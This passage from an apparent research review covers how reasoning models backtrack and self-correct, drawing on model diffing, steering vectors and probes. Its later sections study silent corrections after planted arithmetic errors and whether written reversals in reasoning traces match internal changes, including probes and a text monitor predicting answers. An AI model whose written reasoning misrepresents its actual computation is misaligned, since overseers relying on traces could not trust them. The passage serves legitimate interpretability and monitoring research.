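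The base model activations came from reading the distilled model's traces, which are full of "Wait"s. Representing that a hesitant writer is about to change course would help a network predict text. The direction could therefore reflect an expectation about another writer's text, and it might be absent when Llama-3.1-8B solves a problem in its own style. Computing the direction from the base model's own solutions would show which is true. Counting "wait" and "hmm" would also miss cases where the base model reconsidered in other words.

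### Turning a base model into a reasoning model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to turn a base model into its reasoning counterpart by adding a few simple parts, then measured how much of the reasoning model's improvement over the base model they had reproduced. They call this method constructive model diffing. The July 2026 version of the paper covers nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models were trained with RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero), four were distilled (R1-Distill), and QwQ-32B was trained first on example traces and then with rewards.

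The method has three parts:

1. **Categories of sentence.** The researchers collected about 430,000 sentences from the reasoning models' traces and averaged the activations within each sentence. A very small sparse autoencoder, with 5 to 15 features in the versions they chose, sorted the sentences into categories. A language model named each category from examples, such as "Performing Calculations" or "Problem Decomposition".
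2. **Category vectors.** The base model read the reasoning model's traces. Wherever its most likely next token differed from the one in the trace, the researchers looked up the category c that was most active in the reasoning model. They trained one vector v for each category, along with a small network that sets the strength α, to make the base model predict the token in the trace. Steering replaces the base model's activation h with h + α(h, c)v.
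3. **A rule for when to steer.** On a new problem, both models predict each token. If they agree, that token goes into the answer. If they disagree, the reasoning model's most active category selects a vector, and the steered base model writes the token.

The result is a hybrid, in which the base model does the writing and the reasoning model decides when to intervene. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

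recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH-500, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B 95.8%. The hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap between the other two models (20.7 of 34.7 points).

The table averages the recovery over GSM8K, MATH-500 and another set of 1,000 competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Mean recovery | Tokens steered |
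|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | RL | 95% | 5–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL | 81% | 5–9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 62% | 6–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled | −2% | 12–16% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | −3% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 19% | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 20% | 23–24% |
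| QwQ-32B | Both | 20% | 22–29% |

The RL-trained pairs average 76%. The paper gives 11% for the distilled pairs, which matches its results on GSM8K and MATH-500, but the figure over all three benchmarks is about 8.5%. The category vectors for the RL-trained pairs also predicted the reasoning model's tokens much better on held-out text. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, and that distillation changes the mechanisms or adds new ones.

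In the 1.5B and 32B RL-trained pairs, the full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the category at random cut recovery to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model (−28% and −13%). Steering at random positions gave a recovery of −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. The gains therefore depend on the particular vectors and on when the hybrid applies them.

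### What the recovery figures leave open

A hybrid gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which processes the whole solution, marks every token where it would have written something else, and picks the category. The network that sets the strength was also trained on the reasoning model's traces. In a 400-token solution with 12% of tokens steered, the reasoning model makes 48 choices among 15 categories, which is in principle more than enough to specify a three-digit number. It is therefore not obvious that, as the paper argues, a few vectors on a small share of tokens can't carry enough information to dictate an answer.

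The distilled pairs are better evidence against this worry, because they show that guidance from a strong model isn't enough by itself. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores 97.5% on MATH-500, slightly more than Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, and it intervened about twice as often in the same base model, but its hybrid recovered only 15% of the gap.

But the contrast could come from differences in writing style. Open-Reasoner-Zero writes orderly numbered steps, much as its base model does when it reasons well, while the R1-Distill models ramble in the first person. In the hybrid for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 82% of the interventions on MATH-500 were in the category "Problem Restatement", which covers sentences like "Okay, so I have this problem". Pushing a base model to restate the problem in R1's style probably doesn't help it much, whatever mechanisms it has.

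The base model received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. The researchers wanted any reasoning in the hybrid to come from the vectors. The gap between the base and reasoning models therefore includes whatever the base model would have gained from the same instruction, and vectors for "Problem Decomposition" may partly replace that instruction.

<!-- -->

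Low recovery is also ambiguous because, as the paper acknowledges, the distilled models may have new mechanisms or the vectors may be too crude to reach old ones. Recovery rises with size among the distilled models, and Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models already have more of the mechanisms that the traces teach. Among the RL-trained models, recovery on MATH-500 falls with size, from 95% for the 0.5B model to 60% for the 32B model. The 32B model also improved more in training, by 35 points compared with 9, and some of that improvement may involve more than learning when to use existing mechanisms.

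The most important limit for backtracking is that none of the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models has a category for checking its own work, so the 76% mostly reflects calculating, planning and stating results. This is unsurprising, since these models almost never write "wait". Four of the five models that learned from traces do have a self-checking category, such as "Self-Checking" in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which includes sentences like "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" The fifth, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has only a broader category for pauses and transitions such as "Hmm" and "Let me think".

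The hybrid for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B can still check an answer. On one problem that the unsteered base model got wrong, it first found a maximum of 1, wrote that "this seems to be an underestimation", tried other values and reached the correct answer, 17. One example isn't enough to tell how much of the recovery comes from such checks. But the example fits the timing account, as does the finding that Qwen2.5-3B used much the same attention heads to check Countdown answers before reinforcement learning.

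### One pair of models, two results

The two studies' results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B seem to conflict. Ward and colleagues found that the model reuses a direction from its base model. In the other study, its hybrid recovered little or nothing (−3% on GSM8K, 1% on MATH-500 and −6% on the third set).

The rewiring account explains both results. Ward and colleagues steered the distilled model, which has the connection from the direction to backtracking. Category vectors are applied to the base model, which on this account lacks that connection, so steering can't trigger backtracking through it. The hesitation output features in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could be a connection of this kind, because they turn signals from the rest of the network into the word "Wait".

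The studies also needn't conflict, because one counted hesitation words and the other counted correct answers. The hybrid's most common interventions on both GSM8K and MATH-500 were for restating the question and for calculation, so its failure may have little to do with backtracking.

The vectors for this pair may also be poor. Their average steering strength was about 0.26, compared with 2 to 5 for the other distilled pairs. Strengths aren't strictly comparable because the vectors can differ in length, but a low value could mean that training didn't produce a useful direction. One could test this by adding Ward and colleagues' direction to the hybrid's set of vectors, or by training a small connection from that direction to the word "Wait" in the base model and seeing whether the base model's checks improve.

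### How small a change is enough

Researchers can also limit what training may change. If a tiny change brings most of the benefit, the base model probably supplied the rest.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, did this for distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, but allowed each weight matrix W only the smallest possible kind of update, a rank-1 adapter:

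W′x = Wx + (a · x)b

The adapter measures how far the input x points along one direction, a, and adds that much of another direction, b. Each of the 64 layers has seven matrices, so there are 448 adapters, which together have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

| Benchmark | Before | Adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
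| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

A rank-1 adapter closely matches the rewiring account, since it reads one direction and writes another. On average, the adapters on the MLPs' gate matrices changed the output most. These matrices largely determine when each neuron is active, and changing them does not change the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. Removing all the MLP adapters badly damaged the model, but with all the attention adapters removed, it still performed better than before training.

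Even a small number of parameters could add something new, because hundreds of adapters in successive layers can combine into something more complex. One adapter is active mainly on "Wait", but steering with individual adapters gave no clear results. The researchers saw an effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation, where the model tended to write "Wait" a lot, which may again be a response to disturbance.

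This result makes the low recoveries for distilled models weaker evidence of new mechanisms. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 can get most of the gain from a very simple change, if that change can connect directions in every layer. Category vectors act in one layer and can't add connections. The comparison is loose, however, because this model started from an instruction-tuned version and was trained on 1,000 traces, while the R1-Distill models were trained on 800,000 samples.

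For reinforcement learning, an even simpler change can work. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights and used rewards to train one steering vector per layer, which the model adds at every token. The table shows accuracy when both training and testing used MATH problems.

| Model | Before | Full RL training | Vectors only |
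|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% |

These vectors are the same at every token, so they can't specify when to act. If they help a model act at the right moments, the timing must come from the base model's own layers. Adding a constant vector could, for instance, bring existing neurons closer to their thresholds, much as the template features seem to do for "Wait". For gains of this kind, even the view that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use its existing mechanisms may overstate what the training adds.

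But much of the rise from 1.5% to 44.5% seems to have come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. The reward counts only boxed answers, and Qwen2.5-1.5B starts at 1.5% largely because it doesn't box its answers. In the constructive diffing experiments, where a language model judged the answers, the same base model scored 39% on MATH-500, though the prompts and sampling also differed.

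In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 12 later checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning across all of them. Only about ten features changed much, mainly in late layers. Those that grew stronger respond to text such as arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas.

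When an answer had to be both correct and in the right format, adding these features to the original model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when format didn't matter, so the features mainly reproduce an improvement in formatting. After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which does look like better reasoning.

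That improvement need not involve new abilities either. Du and colleagues looked at 29 grade-school problems that another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29.

The first word of an answer can affect a model's accuracy. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector in only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and closed more than half of the gap to full training. The vector mostly made the model start its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's effect. A vector one layer earlier did better and worked mostly through the final MLP. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector promoted "Step" instead and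 helped less.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can raise scores a lot with little internal change. They provide less evidence about self-correction, since Sinii and colleagues found vectors that promote openings and structure, and didn't report whether the models backtracked more after training.

### Comparing the two kinds of training directly

Open-Reasoner-Zero and the R1-Distill models differ in both training data and training method. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, removed the difference in data by training two copies of the same base model on the same problems, one with rewards and one on a teacher's full solutions. They did this for Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, then used crosscoders to compare each copy with its base.

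Both copies shared most of their features with the base model. The copy trained on solutions also had many features of its own and had lost some of the base model's. The RL-trained copy had few features of its own. The features most specific to the solution-trained copy appeared early and stayed, while those most specific to the RL-trained copy kept changing until near the end of training.

This agrees with the contrast from constructive diffing, but the crosscoders used the penalty that can make old features look new. A copy whose activations have moved further from the base model's will therefore seem to have more new features, even if training only strengthened old ones. It is safer to conclude that training on solutions changed the activations more.

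Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind the RL-trained models' gains on general-knowledge questions. They found 50 in the 4B model, and amplifying them in the base model corrected 21% to 38% of the answers that the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right. But these are multiple-choice questions, mostly with four options, so a disturbance that moved the model from its wrong answer to a random other option would correct about a third of them. Amplifying random features would show how much of the effect is specific to these 50.

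In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) estimated which attention heads contribute to a model's output on competition problems before and after training. They call a head emergent if it contributes only after training, even though it was already in the network. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuning on reasoning traces produced many emergent heads. About half appeared within 100 steps, and most lasted. Reinforcement learning produced only a few at a time, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward changed.

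Removing emergent heads gave mixed results. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, removing 5 to 10 of them lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.6% to 16.6%, or by three problems. In the 7B version, it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%, or by four problems. Removing heads that only the base model's circuit had used lowered the 1.5B model's AMC score by 13 points, compared with 7 points for emergent heads. If distillation had built essential new mechanisms in the emergent heads, removing them should have lowered accuracy more consistently.

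The method may also pick out heads that affect style rather than reasoning. Park and colleagues found the heads by contrasting openings typical of the base model, such as "To determine", with openings typical of the reasoning model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". A head that helps produce R1's opening would count as emergent even if it did not help solve problems. The difference between training methods was also weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where reinforcement learning eventually activated many heads, much as fine-tuning did.

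Other researchers doubt that the two methods differ so sharply. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several studies in which fine-tuning on traces mostly changed behaviour and created no new reasoning ability. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reviews evidence that the contrast depends on the data, the base model and the length of training. It also points to on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on text the student wrote. This method causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

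This suggests that the source of the training text may matter more than the use of rewards. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which it could already produce, while ordinary distillation trains it on text it might never have produced. Fine-tuning a base model on its own correct solutions, without rewards during training, would separate the effect of the text's source from the effect of rewards. If this produced as few new features as reinforcement learning does, the large changes in distilled models would come from training on unfamiliar text.

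## Corrections the model makes without writing them

Counting how often a model writes "Wait" misses any correction it makes without announcing it. In a **silent correction**, the model leaves an error uncorrected in its reasoning trace but still gives the right final answer.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, give an example from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. The researchers planted an error at the start of the trace and let the model continue:

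1. *Planted in the trace:* Janet uses 3 + 4 = 6 eggs.
2. *The model, still in the trace:* 16 − 6 = 10 eggs are left, so she makes $20.
3. *The model, in the answer section that follows the trace:* 3 + 4 = 7 and 16 − 7 = 9, so she makes $18.

The correction is silent because the model never mentions that the 6 was wrong. But it writes the right sum in the answer section, so it had a chance to redo the calculation in text.

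### Planting the errors

Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write the first lines of a trace for each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, stopping right after an arithmetic mistake. They gave these openings to three R1-Distill models and Qwen3-4B, and each model finished the trace and wrote a final answer. A small model then checked both the trace's conclusion and the final answer against the known solution.

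On GSM8K, the distilled models silently corrected the error in 55% to 77% of cases and corrected it inside the trace in fewer than 6%. On MATH-500, they made silent corrections in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B behaved very differently. It fixed the error inside the trace in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of MATH-500 cases, and made silent corrections in only 20% of GSM8K cases. (For MATH-500, the paper gives its silent rate as 10.8% in one place and 5.8% in another.)

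Phan and colleagues believe they are the first to document this behaviour in reasoning models, though it was already known in ordinary models. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Yee, Li and colleagues changed numbers in the written solutions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and found that the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

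Not every model can make unwritten corrections. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) studied models on small Sudoku puzzles and reported no case in which a model corrected an error without first writing that it had made one.

### Detecting the error or solving the problem again

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the planted error internally and correct it after the trace. But a model could also get the right answer because it had memorized it, or because it solves the problem again in the answer section. If it solves the problem again, it only has to compute 7 after "3 + 4 =" instead of copying the earlier 6, and it can do that without detecting that the 6 was a mistake.

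The researchers varied the experiment to test these alternatives. The table shows how often each model made a silent correction on GSM8K.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill 8B | R1-Distill 14B | R1-Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| New problems with different numbers | 49% | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Question removed before the answer | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
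| Answer starts "Based on my thinking above" | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |
| Trace closed right after the error | 81% | 67% | 78% | 80% |

The rates stayed high on GSM8K problems that GPT-5 had rewritten with different names and numbers, so memorized answers can't be the main explanation.

Removing the question shows that the model doesn't need to reread it. However, the model can still solve the problem again from the trace, which includes the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for muffins and the price. The required opening words don't prevent this, because the model can write "Based on my thinking above" and then redo the calculation.

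The last row fits the idea that the answer section works as a second attempt. When the trace was closed right after the mistake, Qwen3-4B made silent corrections as often as the 32B model did. Its rate in the original experiment may therefore have been low only because it had usually fixed the error before the answer section began.

The answer section can still depend on the trace. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports that in R1-Distill models, the answer tokens consistently attend to the trace, and small changes to the trace's activations can flip the answer. A model could take the facts and the plan from its trace and still recompute the sums in the answer section.

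Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested how much it matters whether a model writes an explanation before its answer. They changed the conclusion at the end of finished traces, then either let the model explain first or made it answer at once. On GPQA Diamond, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B followed a bluntly altered conclusion 40% of the time when answering at once, but only 17% of the time when explaining first. Writing therefore helps the model reject a wrong conclusion. The model often rejected the altered conclusion without writing too, but it could have relied on the original reasoning, which was still in the trace.

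Reinforcement learning may strengthen this tendency. Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with further training by reinforcement learning. Averaged over both ways of answering and both blunt and well-argued changes, it followed the altered conclusion 30% of the time on GPQA Diamond, compared with 41% for the original model. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the rates were 50% and 82%.

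The size of the error also helps separate the explanations. A model that simply recalculates should recover equally often whether a number is off by 1 or by 101. All three models that Yee and colleagues tested recovered more often from the larger error. In Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, most of the increase came from silent corrections, which suggests that something in these models responded to how implausible the number was. In GPT-4, silent corrections were rarer with the larger error, and written ones were more common.

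A second experiment on GPT-4 suggests the opposite. Yee and colleagues compared errors in numbers that had appeared correctly earlier in the text with errors in newly calculated numbers, where the wrong number was sometimes repeated later. Written corrections were most common when the correct number had appeared earlier and least common when the wrong number was repeated. Silent corrections depended much less on these clues, as one would expect if the model were redoing the calculation instead of noticing a mismatch.

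Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that whether a model recovers from an error depends far more on the difficulty of the task than on the size of the error. They altered one step in solutions that Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary model, had got right, and had it continue from that step. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. Whether they added 1 to a number or roughly doubled it changed these rates by at most four percentage points. This fits recalculation, since a model can redo an easy sum without its earlier text but may need that text for a hard one. However, the gap between the tasks could also arise because errors in hard sums are harder to detect.

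Jia and Mu ran the same test on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but altered steps in the explanation after the trace. On GSM8K, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 84% of cases, corrected the error in words in 11%, and got the answer wrong in 5%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the shares were 41%, 42% and 17%. They attribute the low rate of wrong answers to reinforcement learning, but this model was distilled, and it may also have copied correct results from the trace.

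The distinction between silent and written corrections is less reliable than these figures suggest. When Jia and Mu gave their language-model judge four sets of instructions, the share of Gemma's recoveries that it classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97% of a sample. Most of their disagreements with the judge were over corrections that it classed as written and they classed as silent. The instructions did not affect the count of wrong answers.

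Together, the experiments rule out memorization and make recalculation the simplest explanation for most silent corrections in the R1-Distill models. Comparing each model's answers to the same problem after the faulty trace and after an empty one would show whether the planted error affects the answer. Making the model give a number immediately after the faulty trace would show whether it can correct the error without writing out the sum.

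### Silent corrections in natural traces

Silent corrections become very rare when nobody plants an error. In Phan and colleagues' unaltered runs, the trace reached a wrong conclusion but the model still gave the right answer in 0.2% to 1.9% of GSM8K cases and at most 0.4% of MATH-500 cases.

Part of the reason is that the traces were seldom wrong. Of the GSM8K traces that ended in a wrong conclusion, the models corrected between 5% and 11% in the answer section, still far below the rate for planted errors. Phan and colleagues infer that the models don't use their critique ability on ordinary traces, but the kind of error could also explain the gap. Any of these models can correct a planted mistake in adding 3 and 4, but a model will probably repeat a mistake of its own, such as misreading the question, on a second attempt.

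*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also searched natural text for errors that models had silently repaired in a later step, and found them only where the model had probably seen the problem in training.

For more recent models, there is only an upper limit on how often silent corrections occur. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write numbered solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. Some of these may not be silent corrections, because the false step may not have affected the answer, or a second error may have cancelled it out. The solutions were also written for a reader, so they may differ from the models' own reasoning traces.

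### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for a direction in the activations that accounts for silent correction. They ran 1,000 GSM8K training questions twice each, once normally and once with a planted error. The answer was right in both runs, but the trace was right only in the normal one. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer section, took the difference of means between the planted and normal runs, and called the result the **critique vector**. Question difficulty can't explain this difference, because both runs use the same questions.

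The logit lens shows that the vector from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B promotes "Wait", "however", "but" and a Chinese phrase for "but actually". The vector from Qwen3-4B promotes "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually".

To test the vector's effects, they added it to one layer or subtracted it while the model worked on two tasks. In the first, from the ProcessBench benchmark, the model had to find the first wrong step in someone else's solution or report that there was none. In the second, it had to reach the right answer after a planted error. The table shows accuracy with the vector subtracted, without steering, and with it added.

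| Model | Finding wrong steps | Recovering from planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 / 78.7 / 81.2% | 25.0 / 42.4 / 63.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.0 / 40.5 / 43.0% | 53.4 / 57.0 / 73.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.5 / 72.1 / 73.8% | 73.7 / 81.0 / 85.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.0 / 75.7 / 77.9% | 69.7 / 79.4 / 86.3% |

The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers measured them on the same training questions they used to choose the layer with the largest effect. On the test questions, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%.

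On ordinary benchmarks, the effects were small and uneven. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rose from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, which is one more problem out of 30. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 1.4 points on MATH-500 but lost a point on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 62.9%, but the unsteered score looks wrong. The same model scored 96% on GSM8K in the experiment on natural traces, and a different sampling setting is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

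Still, these effects are more consistent than those of most attempts to steer recovery. Steering along Yuan and colleagues' error direction hardly improved reasoning. When Jia and Mu steered Gemma along a direction that predicted whether an error would spread, none of 726 silent recoveries changed. Combining eight directions at the strongest setting changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the error had spread.

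### Critique or disagreement

The critique vector may represent a general tendency to disagree with earlier text, which is simpler than error detection. The answer section contradicts the trace in every planted run used to build the vector and agrees with it in every normal run. Words like "but" and "Nope" fit either explanation equally well.

Phan and colleagues considered a related worry, that the activations reflect only the presence of a corrupted trace. To test this, they took a probe that separated the planted runs from the normal ones almost perfectly and applied it to planted runs in which the model had not recovered. It classed 64% to 68% of these as recoveries. They regard this as close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and conclude that the probe detects recovery. But a probe that responded only to recovery should have grouped nearly all of these failures with the normal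 runs, so this one seems to respond partly to the corruption.

In a second, stronger test, they trained a new probe to distinguish recoveries from failures when both followed a planted error. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Corruption alone can't explain that result, but disagreement between the answer and the trace could, because only the recovered answers contradict the trace.

The steering results don't settle the matter either. Adding the vector raised accuracy by about five points on solutions that contained an error, where the model had to identify the faulty step to score. On correct solutions it sometimes caused false alarms, most clearly in Qwen3-4B, but these lowered accuracy by less than the vector raised it on faulty solutions. The vector could produce this pattern by making the model more willing to object in general. Suppose a model misses 30 of 100 faulty solutions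 and wrongly objects to 5 of 100 correct ones. If it becomes more willing to object, it may start reporting errors it could already locate, and its total score will rise.

As a control, Phan and colleagues steered with the input embedding of the word "wrong", which had small and inconsistent effects. This shows that the critique vector isn't just that word, but an input embedding may mean little in a middle layer. A vector built from answers that dispute a *correct* trace would be a more informative control. If it improved error detection as much as the critique vector does, the effect would come from disagreement.

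### Reversals in hidden states

In the experiments above, the corrected sum still appears as text, but Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, can change its answer before it writes anything. It is a **latent reasoning model**, which means it does extra computation in its activations instead of writing a trace as other reasoning models do. Cui and Ye (2026) tracked its answers during this computation in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*.

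Huginn has two layers that read the prompt, a block of four layers that it can run many times, and two layers that turn the result into token probabilities. If e is the processed prompt and h the hidden state, then after pass i

hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁, e) and pᵢ = softmax(C(hᵢ))

R is the repeated block, C is the output stage, and the starting state h₀ is random. Because the developers varied the number of passes during training, the output stage can decode the state after any pass. The probabilities pᵢ are exactly what the model would output if it stopped after pass i, whereas the logit lens gives only an approximation in an ordinary transformer.

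Cui and Ye gave the model 260 questions with four options each, put the options in 25 different orders, and ran 30 passes. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row, another later led for at least three, and the second became the final answer. In one example, the model first favours "fish" as the classification of a starfish, then switches to "echinoderm".

By this definition, 32% of cases contained a reversal, and the new answer was right in 52% of reversals. The abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time. That is far above the 25% chance level Cui and Ye use, and also far above one third, which is a fairer baseline because their breakdown covers only the three wrong options.

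They also report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal. This is probably a relative difference, of roughly 52% against 39%, since a gap of 34 points would put accuracy in the other cases below random guessing. They conclude that revising makes the model more accurate, but the questions that prompt reversals may differ from the rest. Comparing the answers just before and just after each reversal, including any reversals away from a right answer, would measure the benefit directly.

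The probabilities took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When no option was correct, the model stayed uncertain through all 30 passes.

Other tests of Huginn found less structure. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it short arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and checked whether the intermediate result, 6, appeared before the final one, 7. The two rose together in the early passes, with the final result ahead. The intermediate result usually overtook it around the sixth pass, which could mean that the model was re-evaluating its answer, but Lu and colleagues did not test this. On GSM8K, going from 4 to 32 passes raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, compared with at least 24.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

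Huginn may also be unusual. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined eight models that reuse their layers in this way. In six of them, 76% to 89% of answer tokens already had their final top-ranked candidate after the first pass. A seventh had settled almost all of its answer tokens by the second pass. Only Huginn settled them gradually, taking 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90%.

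Stronger evidence of search inside hidden states comes from models built for the purpose. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) studied problems that require following a chain of links, and replaced one hidden state with the state from a version of the problem where one link was different. In one design, the replacement redirected the answer in a pattern that fits a search moving forward one link at a time, though the pattern was less clear in a second design. But following a chain forward doesn't require the model to abandon an answer.

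A reversal in Huginn also differs from backtracking in a reasoning trace. Huginn changes its prediction for a single token without writing a claim it could reread or adding "Wait" to the text. Cui and Ye suggest that written reasoning may be an imperfect account of a similar hidden search, but they did not test a model that writes its reasoning.

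## Whether a written change of mind reflects a change inside the model

A silent correction changes the outcome without any written reversal. A model may also write that it has changed its mind when its internal answer hasn't changed. Anyone who reads a reasoning trace to learn why a model gave its answer needs to know how common this is.

A "genuine" revision can mean three different things, and each needs its own test:

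- **Change.** The model's internal answer changes near the written reversal.
- **Effect.** The written passage affects what follows, including the final answer.
- **Reason.** The reason given in the text is what actually triggered the reversal.

Each of these can hold without the other two, as some made-up cases show.

| Case | Change | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| While reviewing the options, the model drifts from B to C. It then writes "Wait, the date rules out B", although the date played no part and it would have answered C anyway. | Yes | No | No |
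| The model writes "Wait, is 12 × 12 really 144?" out of habit, confirms it, and copies the 144 from this line into its next step. | No | Yes | No |
| The model is unsure how it rounded √2, writes "Wait, let me compute that again" and gets the same answer. Nothing later depends on the check. | No | No | Yes |

A slip that the model fixes two lines later is harder to classify. Suppose the model writes 17 × 6 = 92, adds 8 to get 100, then writes "no, 17 × 6 is 102" and continues with 110. The correction affects everything that follows. But if the model did not yet have an answer to the whole problem, a study that tracks only changes in that answer would miss the correction.

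### Whether the internal answer changes

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice from an unfinished trace:

- An **attention probe** takes a weighted average of the activations at all the tokens so far, using weights it has learned, and predicts which option the model will choose.
- In **forced answering**, the researchers cut the trace off and make the model choose at once.
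- A **monitor**, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text so far and names the option the model has settled on, or reports that the text doesn't show one yet.

All three predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. Ordinary probes that read a single token did little better than chance.

The experiments mainly used DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, both trained with reinforcement learning, on two sets of four-option questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the attention probe and forced answering predicted the model's final answer with high accuracy from the beginning of the trace, well before the monitor could. On GPQA Diamond, which needs several steps of reasoning, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved together.

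To measure this, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on the harder GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss, the difference fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so its text and its internal answer don't come as close together on harder questions as DeepSeek-R1's do.

Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU, the probe for the smallest R1-Distill model (1.5 billion parameters) started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. The small model seems to have to reason through questions that DeepSeek-R1 can answer from memory.

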